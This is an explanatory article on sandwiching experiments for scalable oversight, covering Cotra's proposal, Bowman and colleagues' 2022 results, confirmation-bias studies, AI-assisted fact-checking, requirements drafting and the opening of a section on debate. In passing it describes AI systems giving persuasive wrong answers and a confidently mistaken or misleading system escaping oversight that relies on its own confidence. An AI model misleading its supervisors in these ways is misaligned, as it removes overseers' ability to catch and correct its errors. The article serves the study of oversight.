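# Sandwiching as a test of scalable oversight, and benchmarks written by AI models

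## What is sandwiching, and what was it meant to test?

Sandwiching is an experimental design from AI safety research that tests whether people can supervise an AI system that is better than they are at a task. Researchers pick a task on which the system outperforms ordinary participants but falls short of specialists. The participants try to get good work out of the system without the specialists' help, and the specialists judge the result at the end. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it in more detail and tested a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to evaluation datasets that language models, rather than people, annotate.

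Sandwiching was designed to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems in ways that still work when the systems outperform their supervisors at the task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of steering language models, doesn't guarantee this. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer, so the method works about as well as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't tell, training rewards answers that look good to them, whether or not the answers are good.

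Researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" in other senses, and the differences matter for what sandwiching can test. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace it to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, where the problem was how to make good use of limited human attention when people can check only a small part of what a system does. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, uses it more narrowly, for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Sandwiching addresses a shortage of ability in human supervisors. A programmer who could check any single page of code but has ten thousand pages to review is short of time instead. Bodkin and colleagues argue that this problem of volume will overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. They also report no documented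 case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, which leaves experiments as the main evidence on whether the protocols work.

### Why nobody can run the test directly

Suppose a company claims to have a method for supervising AI systems that are better than all people at designing drugs. The company can't test the method until such a system exists, and even then nobody can check the results, because the system is better at drug design than anyone checking its work. A supervisor could follow the method faithfully, become confident in a wrong conclusion, and discover the mistake only when patients fell ill.

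Trying an oversight technique on current systems in the obvious way does not help much either. Bowman and colleagues point out that such techniques are often both unnecessary and cumbersome on these systems. If a chemist can read an answer and see that it is wrong, an elaborate protocol for checking it adds nothing, and the protocol's success or failure is hard to interpret.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, had already explained why human judges fail. Some questions require knowledge the judge lacks. For example, deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may require knowing both medicine and law. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system for a city, take more thought than a person has time for. People also bring biases to their judgements. As AI systems improve, they become able to give plausible answers with errors that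 are hard to spot. This can happen even if a system isn't trying to deceive anyone, because training that rewards the answers people call best doesn't distinguish true answers from persuasive ones.

As a remedy, Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played the parts of the AI systems, so that research on judges would not have to wait for better machine learning. *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits their paper with anticipating sandwiching. Cotra added a way to run the experiment with a real model whose ability falls between that of non-experts and experts.

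### Cotra's proposal

She started with the example of asking GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, what to do when you are sick. GPT-3's training text included a great deal of medicine, probably enough for it to give better advice than a person would get by asking strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it did not reliably give that advice, because by default it continued a prompt the way some random internet user might have. Bowman and colleagues use the same example and add that the model had also memorised outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts, so a confident answer could have come from any of these.

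A model like this may well be better at medicine than the people asking it for advice, though it is not better than doctors. Cotra suggested having people who know little medicine try to get good advice from the model, then using doctors to judge whether they succeeded. The lay participants are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a far more capable future system, but doctors can still check the model's advice.

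The task should be one that is hard to score automatically. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero probably plays moves that top professionals could not recognise as good, but its training doesn't need their supervision because the rules of Go determine who won. No comparable rules determine whether health advice is good. Cotra called tasks of this sort "fuzzy", and they include most of what people want from language models.

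In her recipe for a project, researchers first train the model on demonstrations and feedback from experts, for instance software engineers teaching it to write short functions. This shows what the model can do under good supervision. They then try to reach the same performance using only people who cannot code. In a translation project, fluent speakers of French and English would set the standard, and people who know only one of the two languages would try to match it, perhaps with a dictionary. The aim is for the less capable group to reproduce the judgements of the more capable one.

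Cotra left open how they might do so, but offered some guesses, which included training models to explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, splitting a hard question among many people, having the model justify its answers in simpler language, and finding ways to separate participants' good judgements from their noise. Bowman and colleagues sketch a cruder approach for the medical case, in which participants ask the model the same question in many different ways and accept its advice only if both the advice and the reasons for it are consistent and the reasons sound reasonable. They do not expect this to be reliable in every case, and the model would presumably repeat a medical myth consistently if the myth were common enough online.

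One early reader thought there was an 80% chance that the problem has no solution that generalises across domains without major conceptual progress. He compared it to drawing up a contract, where a business owner who knows what she wants but not the law relies on a lawyer who knows the law but only roughly what she wants. People have worked this way for centuries, yet an owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract. Cotra granted that he might be right, but answered that trying to solve sandwiching problems could itself produce the conceptual progress. The comparison shows that the difficulty is old and arises with good lawyers as much as with language models, which is a reason not to expect better prompting to fix it quickly.

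### The three roles

Bowman and colleagues define the non-experts as people who understand the task and try in good faith to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge needed both to perform it and to check the model's performance. They need to achieve both reliable performance and justified confidence that it is reliable. A group that gets 90% of its answers right but can't tell which ones are right has solved only part of the problem.

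The model has most or all of the knowledge the task needs but does not reliably apply it. Its unassisted answers are significantly worse than the experts'.

The expert evaluators can do everything needed to oversee the task. Their judgement serves as the upper bound on the quality of supervision anyone could give the model, and the experiment uses it only as a reference.

The strictest rule of the design is therefore that experts contribute nothing until the end, not even through things they have already written. In the medical example, the non-clinicians may not consult a clinician or open a medical textbook. This makes the task artificially hard, since anyone who really wanted medical advice from a model would start by hiring doctors. But it matches the situation of people supervising a system better than every expert, who would have no expert able to fill that role. If expertise enters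 through a reference book or a well-chosen set of worked examples, the experiment measures how useful that expertise was.

### Capable and aligned

A model that does poorly on a medical task might lack supervision, or it might simply be bad at medicine. To separate these explanations, Bowman and colleagues define capability and alignment in relation to each other, one task at a time. A model is capable of a task if some small-to-moderate intervention makes it perform well. The intervention could be fine-tuning, meaning a limited amount of further training, or placing a few worked examples in the prompt, as long as it uses only a moderate amount of good task data. The reasoning is that an intervention this limited could not have taught the skill from scratch, so the model must already have had most of it. A model is misaligned on a task if it is capable of it by this standard but still performs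 poorly when someone simply asks.

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of tax questions correctly when given a plain prompt. If brief fine-tuning on accountants' answers raises its score to 85%, the model was capable of the task but misaligned on it, and an oversight technique can try to recover those 25 points. If the same fine-tuning raises the score only to 61%, the model probably doesn't know enough tax law, in which case no supervision can elicit the missing knowledge.

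In Irving and Askell's paper, an aligned system reliably does what people want, on questions of values as well as tax law. Sandwiching uses a narrower definition, under which a harmless model that needs a better prompt counts as misaligned. Success in a sandwiching experiment is therefore evidence that people can draw out a model's knowledge, but weaker evidence that they can supervise a model that works to mislead them. Some protocols, such as debate, partly test for this. When one of two AI debaters has to defend a wrong answer, it has an incentive to make the most compelling case for it, so even a normally helpful model gives the non-experts arguments whose flaws are hard to spot. Bowman and colleagues count this in favour of testing debate by sandwiching.

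### The inner loop and the outer loop

A full research programme has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model. They prompt it, question it, perhaps retrain it, check the output, and try again. Nobody tells them how well they are doing, and they stop when they are convinced that the model performs satisfactorily.

The experts examine the model's behaviour only after the non-experts have finished, and compare it with that of a model aligned under the experts' own careful supervision. Because the non-experts decide when to stop, the comparison tests their confidence as well as their results. If they stop early because they are satisfied with a model that gives bad advice fluently, they have produced the failure that sandwiching is designed to catch, in a setting where it does no harm.

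In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the oversight technique, then run the inner loop again. After enough rounds, they should be able to tell whether any technique of the type under study is sufficient for the task and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The goal is a technique that lets people carry out the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, without expert feedback, across a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models.

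There is a weakness here. Every pass through the outer loop carries some expert information back into the design of the technique. A method that researchers have revised ten times against the verdicts of the same cardiologists may have become a good method for cardiology and for nothing else. The natural check is to take the finished technique to a new field and see whether it works there first time. Cotra's own case for trusting results beyond the tested range depends on something similar: the tools must contain none of the experts' knowledge, and they must work in several domains and for people at several levels of skill. (Whether that is enough once models pass the experts themselves is a separate dispute.)

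### What a project needs

Few combinations of task, model and participants meet these conditions. A follow-up to Cotra's proposal, also from 2021, lists four criteria for sandwiching projects.

A sandwiching project needs a measure of success that tracks what people actually want from the task, based on answers from experts or another source that the researchers treat as correct. It also needs a model that can do better at the task than the people supervising it. The obvious baseline, such as ordinary training on the participants' ratings, should fall well short of the best possible result, mainly because the training signal is wrong. Finally, the researchers need a plausible plan for beating that baseline, preferably a simple one.

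In the weaker form of headroom, a bigger model would do better, but much improvement is also possible at the present size. In the stronger form, bigger models do no better, or stay far below the best possible result at any size. The post favors the stronger form because a failure that persists no matter how capable models become is more likely to be a failure of alignment.

In its worked example, a model answers questions about a document. The model takes in the whole document, but the labellers, the people who supply the training feedback, each see only a snippet of about 200 tokens (perhaps 150 words). The questions require combining information from several places, so no labeller can answer them alone. One approach might use three models. The first learns to judge whether a snippet supports a given answer. The second learns to search the whole document for the quotation that the first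 is most likely to rate as support. The third picks the answer for which such evidence is likely to exist.

The post marks this project out of five on each requirement, and the marks are uneven:

- The measure of success gets 5, since people who read the whole document can say whether an answer is right.
- The plan gets 4. It is natural enough, though a snippet can mislead out of context, and some evidence looks relevant only after several steps of reasoning.
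- The model's advantage gets 3, because it comes from an artificial restriction on reading. Questions hard enough to be interesting might also have defeated the models of 2021.
- Headroom gets 2. A model trained on short documents, which labellers can read in full, might do nearly as well on long ones with no special technique.

As the example shows, researchers in every sandwiching experiment have to choose how to get their non-experts. They can handicap capable people, with a time limit or a restricted view of the material, or they can recruit people who lack the knowledge. A handicap is easy to impose and adjust, and removing it turns the same people into experts. But not having read page 40 is different from being unable to understand it. Real ignorance of law or medicine is closer to the situation that worries people, but testing it requires a model that knows the field well, which was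 harder to find in 2021. The need for a clean measure of success is also in tension with Cotra's original proposal, which called for fuzzy tasks, where such a measure is hardest to get.

### Two common simplifications

Even a project that meets all four requirements is expensive to run in full, because it needs repeated retraining and specialists on call. Bowman and colleagues therefore relax the design in two places. They recommend that researchers start with this simpler version and restore the full one as it becomes clearer which techniques show promise.

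Bowman and colleagues keep the model static. Participants may talk to it, but they cannot fine-tune it or look inside it. Their goal is to reach the best performance that they and the model can achieve together, rather than to produce a model that performs well on its own. Keeping the model static rules out many promising techniques, including all those that rely on training it or inspecting its internals. If participants succeed by conversation alone, Bowman and colleagues regard that as nearly as strong as success in the full design, since the team's answers could later be used to train the model. Failure is harder to interpret, because participants may only have lacked the tools they needed.

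They also replace the live experts with existing labels. If the task is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, no specialist is needed to score it. But then nobody measures how well the model would have performed under expert supervision, and without that precise upper reference a score of 80% is hard to interpret. Using existing labels also pushes research towards questions with one unambiguous answer and away from tasks like advising a sick person. And because scoring relies entirely on the answer key, a team that correctly answers a question the key has wrong loses a point, with no expert to catch the error.

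### Reading the results

With both simplifications, a sandwiching experiment can be summarized by four accuracies. The invented figures below describe three experiments that differ only in how well the non-expert and the model perform together.

| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Experiment A | Experiment B | Experiment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert alone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model alone | 70 | 70 | 70 |
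| Non-expert and model together | 82 | 70 | 60 |
| Expert | 94 | 94 | 94 |

Three of the rows show that the model scores between the non-expert and the expert, as sandwiching requires. It scores 20 points above the non-expert and 24 points below the expert. If the non-expert had scored 75 alone, the experiment would instead have tested whether a competent person can make use of a weaker assistant.

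In all three experiments the non-expert does better with the model than without it, by 32, 20 and 10 points, but we can learn little about oversight from that comparison alone. For the result to count as successful supervision, the non-expert and the model together must at least score higher than the model alone. Only experiment A meets that minimum, which means that the person contributed something the model's plain answers lacked. In experiment B, a participant who copied every answer from the model would have got the same 70. In experiment C, the participants did worse than if they had copied, so they must have talked themselves, or the model, out of more right answers than wrong ones.

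The full aim is for non-experts to match the expert's accuracy. Team A closed half of the 24-point gap between the model and the expert. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), in which non-expert users guide a model that drafts software requirements, similarly measures success by the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. The non-experts were also supposed to earn confidence in their answers, which accuracy doesn't measure. Team A is wrong on 18 questions in 100. If its members flagged most of those as doubtful, someone could check those answers further, but if they were fully confident in all 18, the method would be unsafe for anything important.

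The model-alone score of 70 most needs checking, because it depends on how the researchers prompted the model. If a better prompt would have raised that score to 80 without a human supervisor, then the person in experiment A added 2 points rather than 12.

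## Do non-experts with an AI assistant outperform both themselves and the assistant?

In the first sandwiching experiment, people who could talk to an AI assistant scored far better on hard multiple-choice questions than people who couldn't, and about ten points better than the assistant alone. In a similar later experiment by other researchers, the assistant was right three times out of four. Participants improved on their unaided guesses, but did slightly worse than if they had copied the assistant's answers.

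### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues used a chat model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and two sets of questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice-exam questions for high-school students, undergraduates and professionals, many of which need specialised knowledge that the participants lacked. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The researchers gave participants only five minutes per QuALITY question, but put the whole story into the model's conversation.

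Surge AI, a data-labelling company, hired five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. For each question, they picked one of four options and stated their confidence, from 25% to 100%. The researchers also tested the model alone in three ways. They asked it the question with nothing added, asked it after showing it five solved examples, and had it reason step by step 20 times, taking the answer from the attempt that a separate scoring model rated highest. On MMLU, the third method also included the solved examples.

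| Percentage of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, plain question | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9 | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
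| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

An individual with the model closed about 40% of the gap between the best model-only method and the experts on MMLU, and 37% on QuALITY. The weighted vote of four participants closed about half of the gap on MMLU and 72% on QuALITY. The researchers multiplied the probabilities that the four had given each option and took the option with the highest product, so someone who was guessing had little influence.

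The 90% for MMLU experts is the benchmark's creators' estimate of what a committee of experts would score, which nobody had measured. On MMLU, the model and the unaided person both scored 57.2% when the model was given the plain question. The model outscored individual participants only when its prompt included solved examples from the answer key. With only 100 questions, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

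### How participants questioned the model

The interface did not pass the question to the model, so participants decided what to reveal and when. They could also press a reset button, which cleared the model's memory of the conversation but left the text on their screen. This was useful because the model rarely contradicted itself, so after it made a mistake, its later replies tended to be consistent with that mistake. MMLU conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two resets.

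MMLU participants learned to trust the model on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it helpful to ask for definitions before an answer, because an early wrong answer could bias how they read everything afterwards. In one question, a farmer sells land on condition that later owners build only single-family houses on plots of at least two acres, and the participant had to name this kind of condition. The participant first asked the model about the scenario without giving it the options. After a reset, they asked what each of the four legal terms meant and which would fit a restriction on lot size. After another reset, they gave the model the whole question. The model's answers in both later rounds pointed to a negative covenant, which was correct.

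Participants also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, reset the conversation between questions, and looked for inconsistencies. One participant reported that this left the model less room to invent plausible context to make an answer convincing.

QuALITY participants could do better by asking for a quotation and then searching the story for it. Even when the model paraphrased, it often mentioned a name or an object that they could look up. They found the model much less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it tended to invent things or read too much into weak hints. MMLU participants could check the model only against its other answers. Having a text to check claims against may help explain why the weighted vote did so much better on QuALITY.

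Cross-examination did not always work. One MMLU question asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. Like the successful participants, this one asked for background and then tested options one at a time, each in a fresh conversation. The model called both "laissez-faire" and "authoritarian" false, and the participant chose "democratic", which was wrong. The participant had missed or disregarded a contradiction in the transcript. In one reply the model ranked authoritarian leadership in the middle and laissez-faire last, and in the next it called authoritarian leadership the least effective.

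### Weaknesses of the 2022 result

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which strategies worked. This doesn't seem to have taught them much, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But with the feedback, participants didn't have to judge for themselves whether their method was reliable.

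The researchers also excluded one person from each group of five. Without help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model's best results. Sandwiching requires non-experts, so there is a good reason to exclude them. But the researchers did so after seeing the scores, and it removed a fifth of a very small sample. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion also makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't help people at all.

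The confident errors worry me less as a flaw of the experiment than as a finding.

 

With the assistant, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Rechecking only the less confident answers would therefore have missed roughly 16 of the group's 22 mistakes. This overconfidence is partly due to the voting rule, which multiplies four people's probabilities as if they were independent, even though all four had consulted the same model.

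*Confirmation bias* (2025) raises a different doubt, about where the gain came from. It reanalysed the 2022 transcripts and found that MMLU participants were significantly less likely to be right when their conversation went beyond one turn. It suggests that part of the gain could have come from participants simply answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model told them.

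A rough calculation shows how much that rule could raise scores. Suppose a participant knows 43 of 100 answers and guesses the other 57 from four options. They would get about 57 right, which matches the unaided score. If they instead hand those 57 questions to a model that is right 57% of the time, the total rises to about 76, almost exactly what individuals scored with the assistant. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the rest, so the close match is partly luck. The transcript evidence isn't conclusive either, since harder questions probably led to longer conversations. But participants could have reached the 2022 score without catching any of the model's mistakes. The QuALITY result is harder to explain this way, and participants there may have contributed a different skill.

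The rule stops helping as models improve, because the participant's 43 answers add no information when the model's knowledge already includes all of the participant's.

### A test where participants know almost nothing

The first study in *Confirmation bias* was designed to remove that advantage. Each of the 192 participants, recruited online, answered one two-option question on each of four subjects: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The assistant was an OpenAI chat model from 2023 (GPT-3.5 in one place in the paper and GPT-4 in another). When asked directly, it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and the instructions taught them the questioning strategies from the 2022 experiment. They could not use the web.

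All participants used a form of open consultancy, in which a person questions one AI assistant that may argue for whichever answer it selects. Half also read two arguments from the model beforehand, one for each option. The study separately varied whether participants knew about a possible £6 bonus, which made no significant difference.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%. Participants who had not seen the paired arguments reached 69%, significantly below the model, while those who had seen them reached 73%, not significantly different from it. The arguments gave no significant overall benefit. They did help when the model's answer was wrong, but this result came from an unplanned, exploratory analysis.

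The researchers read all 72 conversations in which a participant got the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant had no mistake to catch. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or did both. The rest were slips, one case of outside help, one of prior knowledge and a few apparently lucky guesses. So people with little background can sometimes find a model's mistakes by questioning it, at least when the model doesn't make those mistakes consistently.

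### Why an accurate assistant is hard to improve on

Each participant saw one question that the model got wrong and three that it got right. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, or about 38%. The overall score implies that they incorrectly answered about 100 of the 576 it got right, or 18%. They were about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one, but they still scored lower than the model alone because it had given three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

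The same reasoning works for any assistant. Let p be the share of questions it gets right, r the share of its wrong answers that the person repairs, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then:

Team accuracy = p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × r

The team beats the assistant only if r ÷ s is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). If the assistant is right 60% of the time, the person has to be more than 1.5 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 75% the figure is 3, at 90% it is 9, and at 99% it is 99. If the participants in this study had repaired and spoiled answers at the same rates with a 60% assistant, they would have raised accuracy to about 64%. The assistant in the 2022 experiment scored between 57% and 67%, depending on the prompt, so its participants faced a much easier test.

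Research on other kinds of AI assistance fits this pattern. *Confirmation bias* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks, and combinations typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. They did better when the people were better than the AI, but oversight is already easy in that case.

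Copying the assistant is a bad solution to this problem, even though it scores well. A person who always defers to the assistant corrects none of its mistakes, and gives no warning if it starts to fail on a new kind of question.

### How checking can deepen a mistake

Participants in the first study had a median of seven minutes per question and could consult only the model. For the second study, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. Participants gave an initial estimate, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, estimated again, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The control group had only these answers and the web. The other group also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they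 could research to check its claims.

The list did not help. The control group got 74% right and the group with the list got 73%. In the first wave, with 67 participants, the list made people significantly worse (72% against 74%). The second wave, with 39, showed no reliable difference. It had better instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but it was also smaller, so it is hard to tell why the harm disappeared. The lists may have failed because they were poor. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert.

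Another ten people did the same task with web search but no AI, and scored 73%. This group is too small to support much, but it is odd that people with both web search and GPT-4's answers scored only 74%, when GPT-4 alone scored 75%. If GPT-4 and the people searching had made different mistakes, a person who weighed both sources well should have beaten both. Two of the ten people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers.

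The researchers' explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what you already believe. Participants expected GPT-4 to be right, and after their research they were, on average, more confident in its answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

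An argument for a wrong conclusion usually contains many true statements. If a participant checks five statements and all five are true, the argument looks more convincing, even though the mistake may be in a sixth. For example, one Lojban question offered two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, which differed in a single word. GPT-4 suggested checking, among other points, whether the opening phrase meant "At the funeral, I". Confirming this could make GPT-4 look careful, but it could not help anyone choose between the translations, because both began with that phrase.

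The study can't fully separate this bias from other causes. Someone who knows that a source is usually right, and then finds misleading web pages that agree with it, could reasonably become more confident in its answer. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to study more than ten people and compare those who saw the AI's answer with those who researched the same questions without it.

*Confirmation bias* also points out that a model's answer can influence an evaluator who hasn't seen it. If you are judging the safety of a system known to be very capable, you can guess what it would claim about itself and may start out half believing it. Hiding the answer from the judge would not remove that expectation.

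### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

If the problem is that people adopt the assistant's conclusion, one remedy is to show them its research without the conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict.

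The raters could search the web themselves, so this was not strict sandwiching. They were online workers whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and individual raters without help were right on 75.1%.

The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was lowest and its accuracy was only 60.5%. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and one group saw two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate.

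| What raters saw | All 280 sentences, % correct | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9 | no clear change | no clear change |

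The 45% is inferred from the other numbers in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but much worse than they did unassisted when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, in which people follow the assistant into mistakes they would not have made alone. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall gain was not statistically significant. Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent over-reliance, and neither did repeated warnings that the output could mislead.

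Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. Raters who saw them did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. The quotations were verbatim, so raters could judge them directly, and they came with no verdict to defer to. Raters may have ignored the bare search results and the paired outputs, which were very long.

Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. With the bonus, unassisted raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, which suggests that the money made them try harder. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. Likewise, in the second *Confirmation bias* study, confidence in wrong answers rose even when participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

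### Dividing the cases between people and AI

The quotations helped on 280 sentences that the researchers had chosen because the AI was unsure about them. On the full set, even assisted raters did not beat the AI. To outperform it, Jain and colleagues combined assistance with what they call hybridization, which means accepting the AI's verdict where it is confident and sending the remaining cases to people.

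The AI fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed. If 62% or fewer agreed, human raters decided the case by majority vote. This sent about 15% of the sentences to the raters and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the raters also saw search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

This works by changing p in the formula above. On the full set, a rater would have to be about seven times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one. On the 280 uncertain sentences, 1.5 times is enough. The approach also limits how much people can add, because they never see the AI's confident mistakes. Even perfect raters could have raised the total only to about 93.5%.

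The quotations did not account for all of the last two points. Some of the raters behind the 91.3% had taken part in earlier rounds, and practice helped a great deal. In a later round, unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start, and hybridization without assistance reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them significantly worse. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to score the method, which probably inflates the result a little.

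A larger limitation for oversight is that hybridization depends on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. That was true of this fact-checker, but human raters would not see the errors of a system that was confidently mistaken or trying to mislead its supervisors. The method is a good use of people's time when there is already reason to trust the system's confidence.

### Steering a model that drafts software requirements

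In all of these experiments, people judge whether an answer is true. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (February 2026), they instead have to get a model to produce what they want. A user asks for a website in a sentence or two, and the model writes a requirements document, which lists what the site should do. The user can't write such a document or tell whether a long one is complete, but knows what the site is for and which features matter, which the model doesn't. There is therefore much more reason to expect a gain over the model alone here than on a law exam.

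The proposed method breaks the request into a tree of small decisions. At each branch the system asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarises the answers, revises the rest of the tree to fit them, and writes the document once it has covered every branch.

The researchers tested the method on 37 cases they built from real websites. For each case, a language model wrote a target document representing what the user wanted, and the score is the share of the target's requirements that the finished document satisfies. They compared the method with coding tools that wrote the document without asking any questions, and with ordinary free conversation.

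| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% is Gemini's relative improvement, from 0.359 to 0.554, over free conversation, the weaker of the two baselines. The gain over the coding tool is 19%, and with Claude it is under 4%. The paper also scores five parts of each document separately, and a simple average of those scores gives Gemini a gain of about 31% over free conversation. For two of the three models, free conversation produced a worse document than asking the user nothing, so the benefit seems to come from well-organised questions rather than from interaction itself.

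The larger problem is that these scores involve no human users. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert, with the target document as its private wishes, and a third model scored the results. On 272 samples, the simulated user matched the human answer 68% of the time, while human annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, so it was a reasonable stand-in for single replies. But this comparison doesn't show that a real person would stay patient and consistent through a whole tree of questions, or would recognise their own wishes in the options offered.

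The researchers also trained the questioning system to avoid prompts that made the simulated user reply "don't care". With GPT-5 writing the documents, this raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding rewards based on the target documents raised it to 0.659, but this uses the reference answer in training, which strict sandwiching does not allow.

One real non-expert used the system with GPT-5 on ten cases. The documents matched the targets better as this person answered more questions, and the person reported detailed control. The study does not compare these results with the same person using free conversation or a coding tool, so the human evidence shows that the process can work for someone, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

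## Do debate and critique make weaker judges more accurate?

Someone who questions a single assistant has to find its mistakes alone. An assistant defending a wrong answer has no incentive to mention the evidence against it, and a person who doesn't know the subject may not know what to ask for. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides between them. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so if lying is harder than refuting a lie, models trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. In critique, a related method that takes less computation, one model answers and another looks for flaws in the answer.

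People who judge debates about a text they can't read are usually more accurate than people who hear from a single adviser. When judges can see everything, the gains are smaller and often disappear. How much debate helps also depends heavily on what the single adviser does.

### One question, with and without an opponent

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University to debate and judge, 12 of them from the undergraduate debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, the set of long stories that Bowman and colleagues had used. Only the debaters could read the story. They could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 copied from the story. The software highlighted copied text so the judge knew it was genuine, and listed all quotations in story order beside the debate. Anything else a debater wrote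 could be false. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop or continue.

In one of the stories, "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov has to switch places with an American colonel in Stockholm. The question was why Pashkov sold small arms to two Cuban agents. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

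The judge began at 50% for each answer. The honest debater quoted a late scene in which the Cubans, now under arrest, "say they've been framed by a fat little Russian". The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer, partly because they had overlooked a mention of arms in the honest debater's evidence. The honest debater pointed this out and quoted Pashkov giving his hospital-gown size as "Short and fat". The judge then moved to 60% for the right answer.

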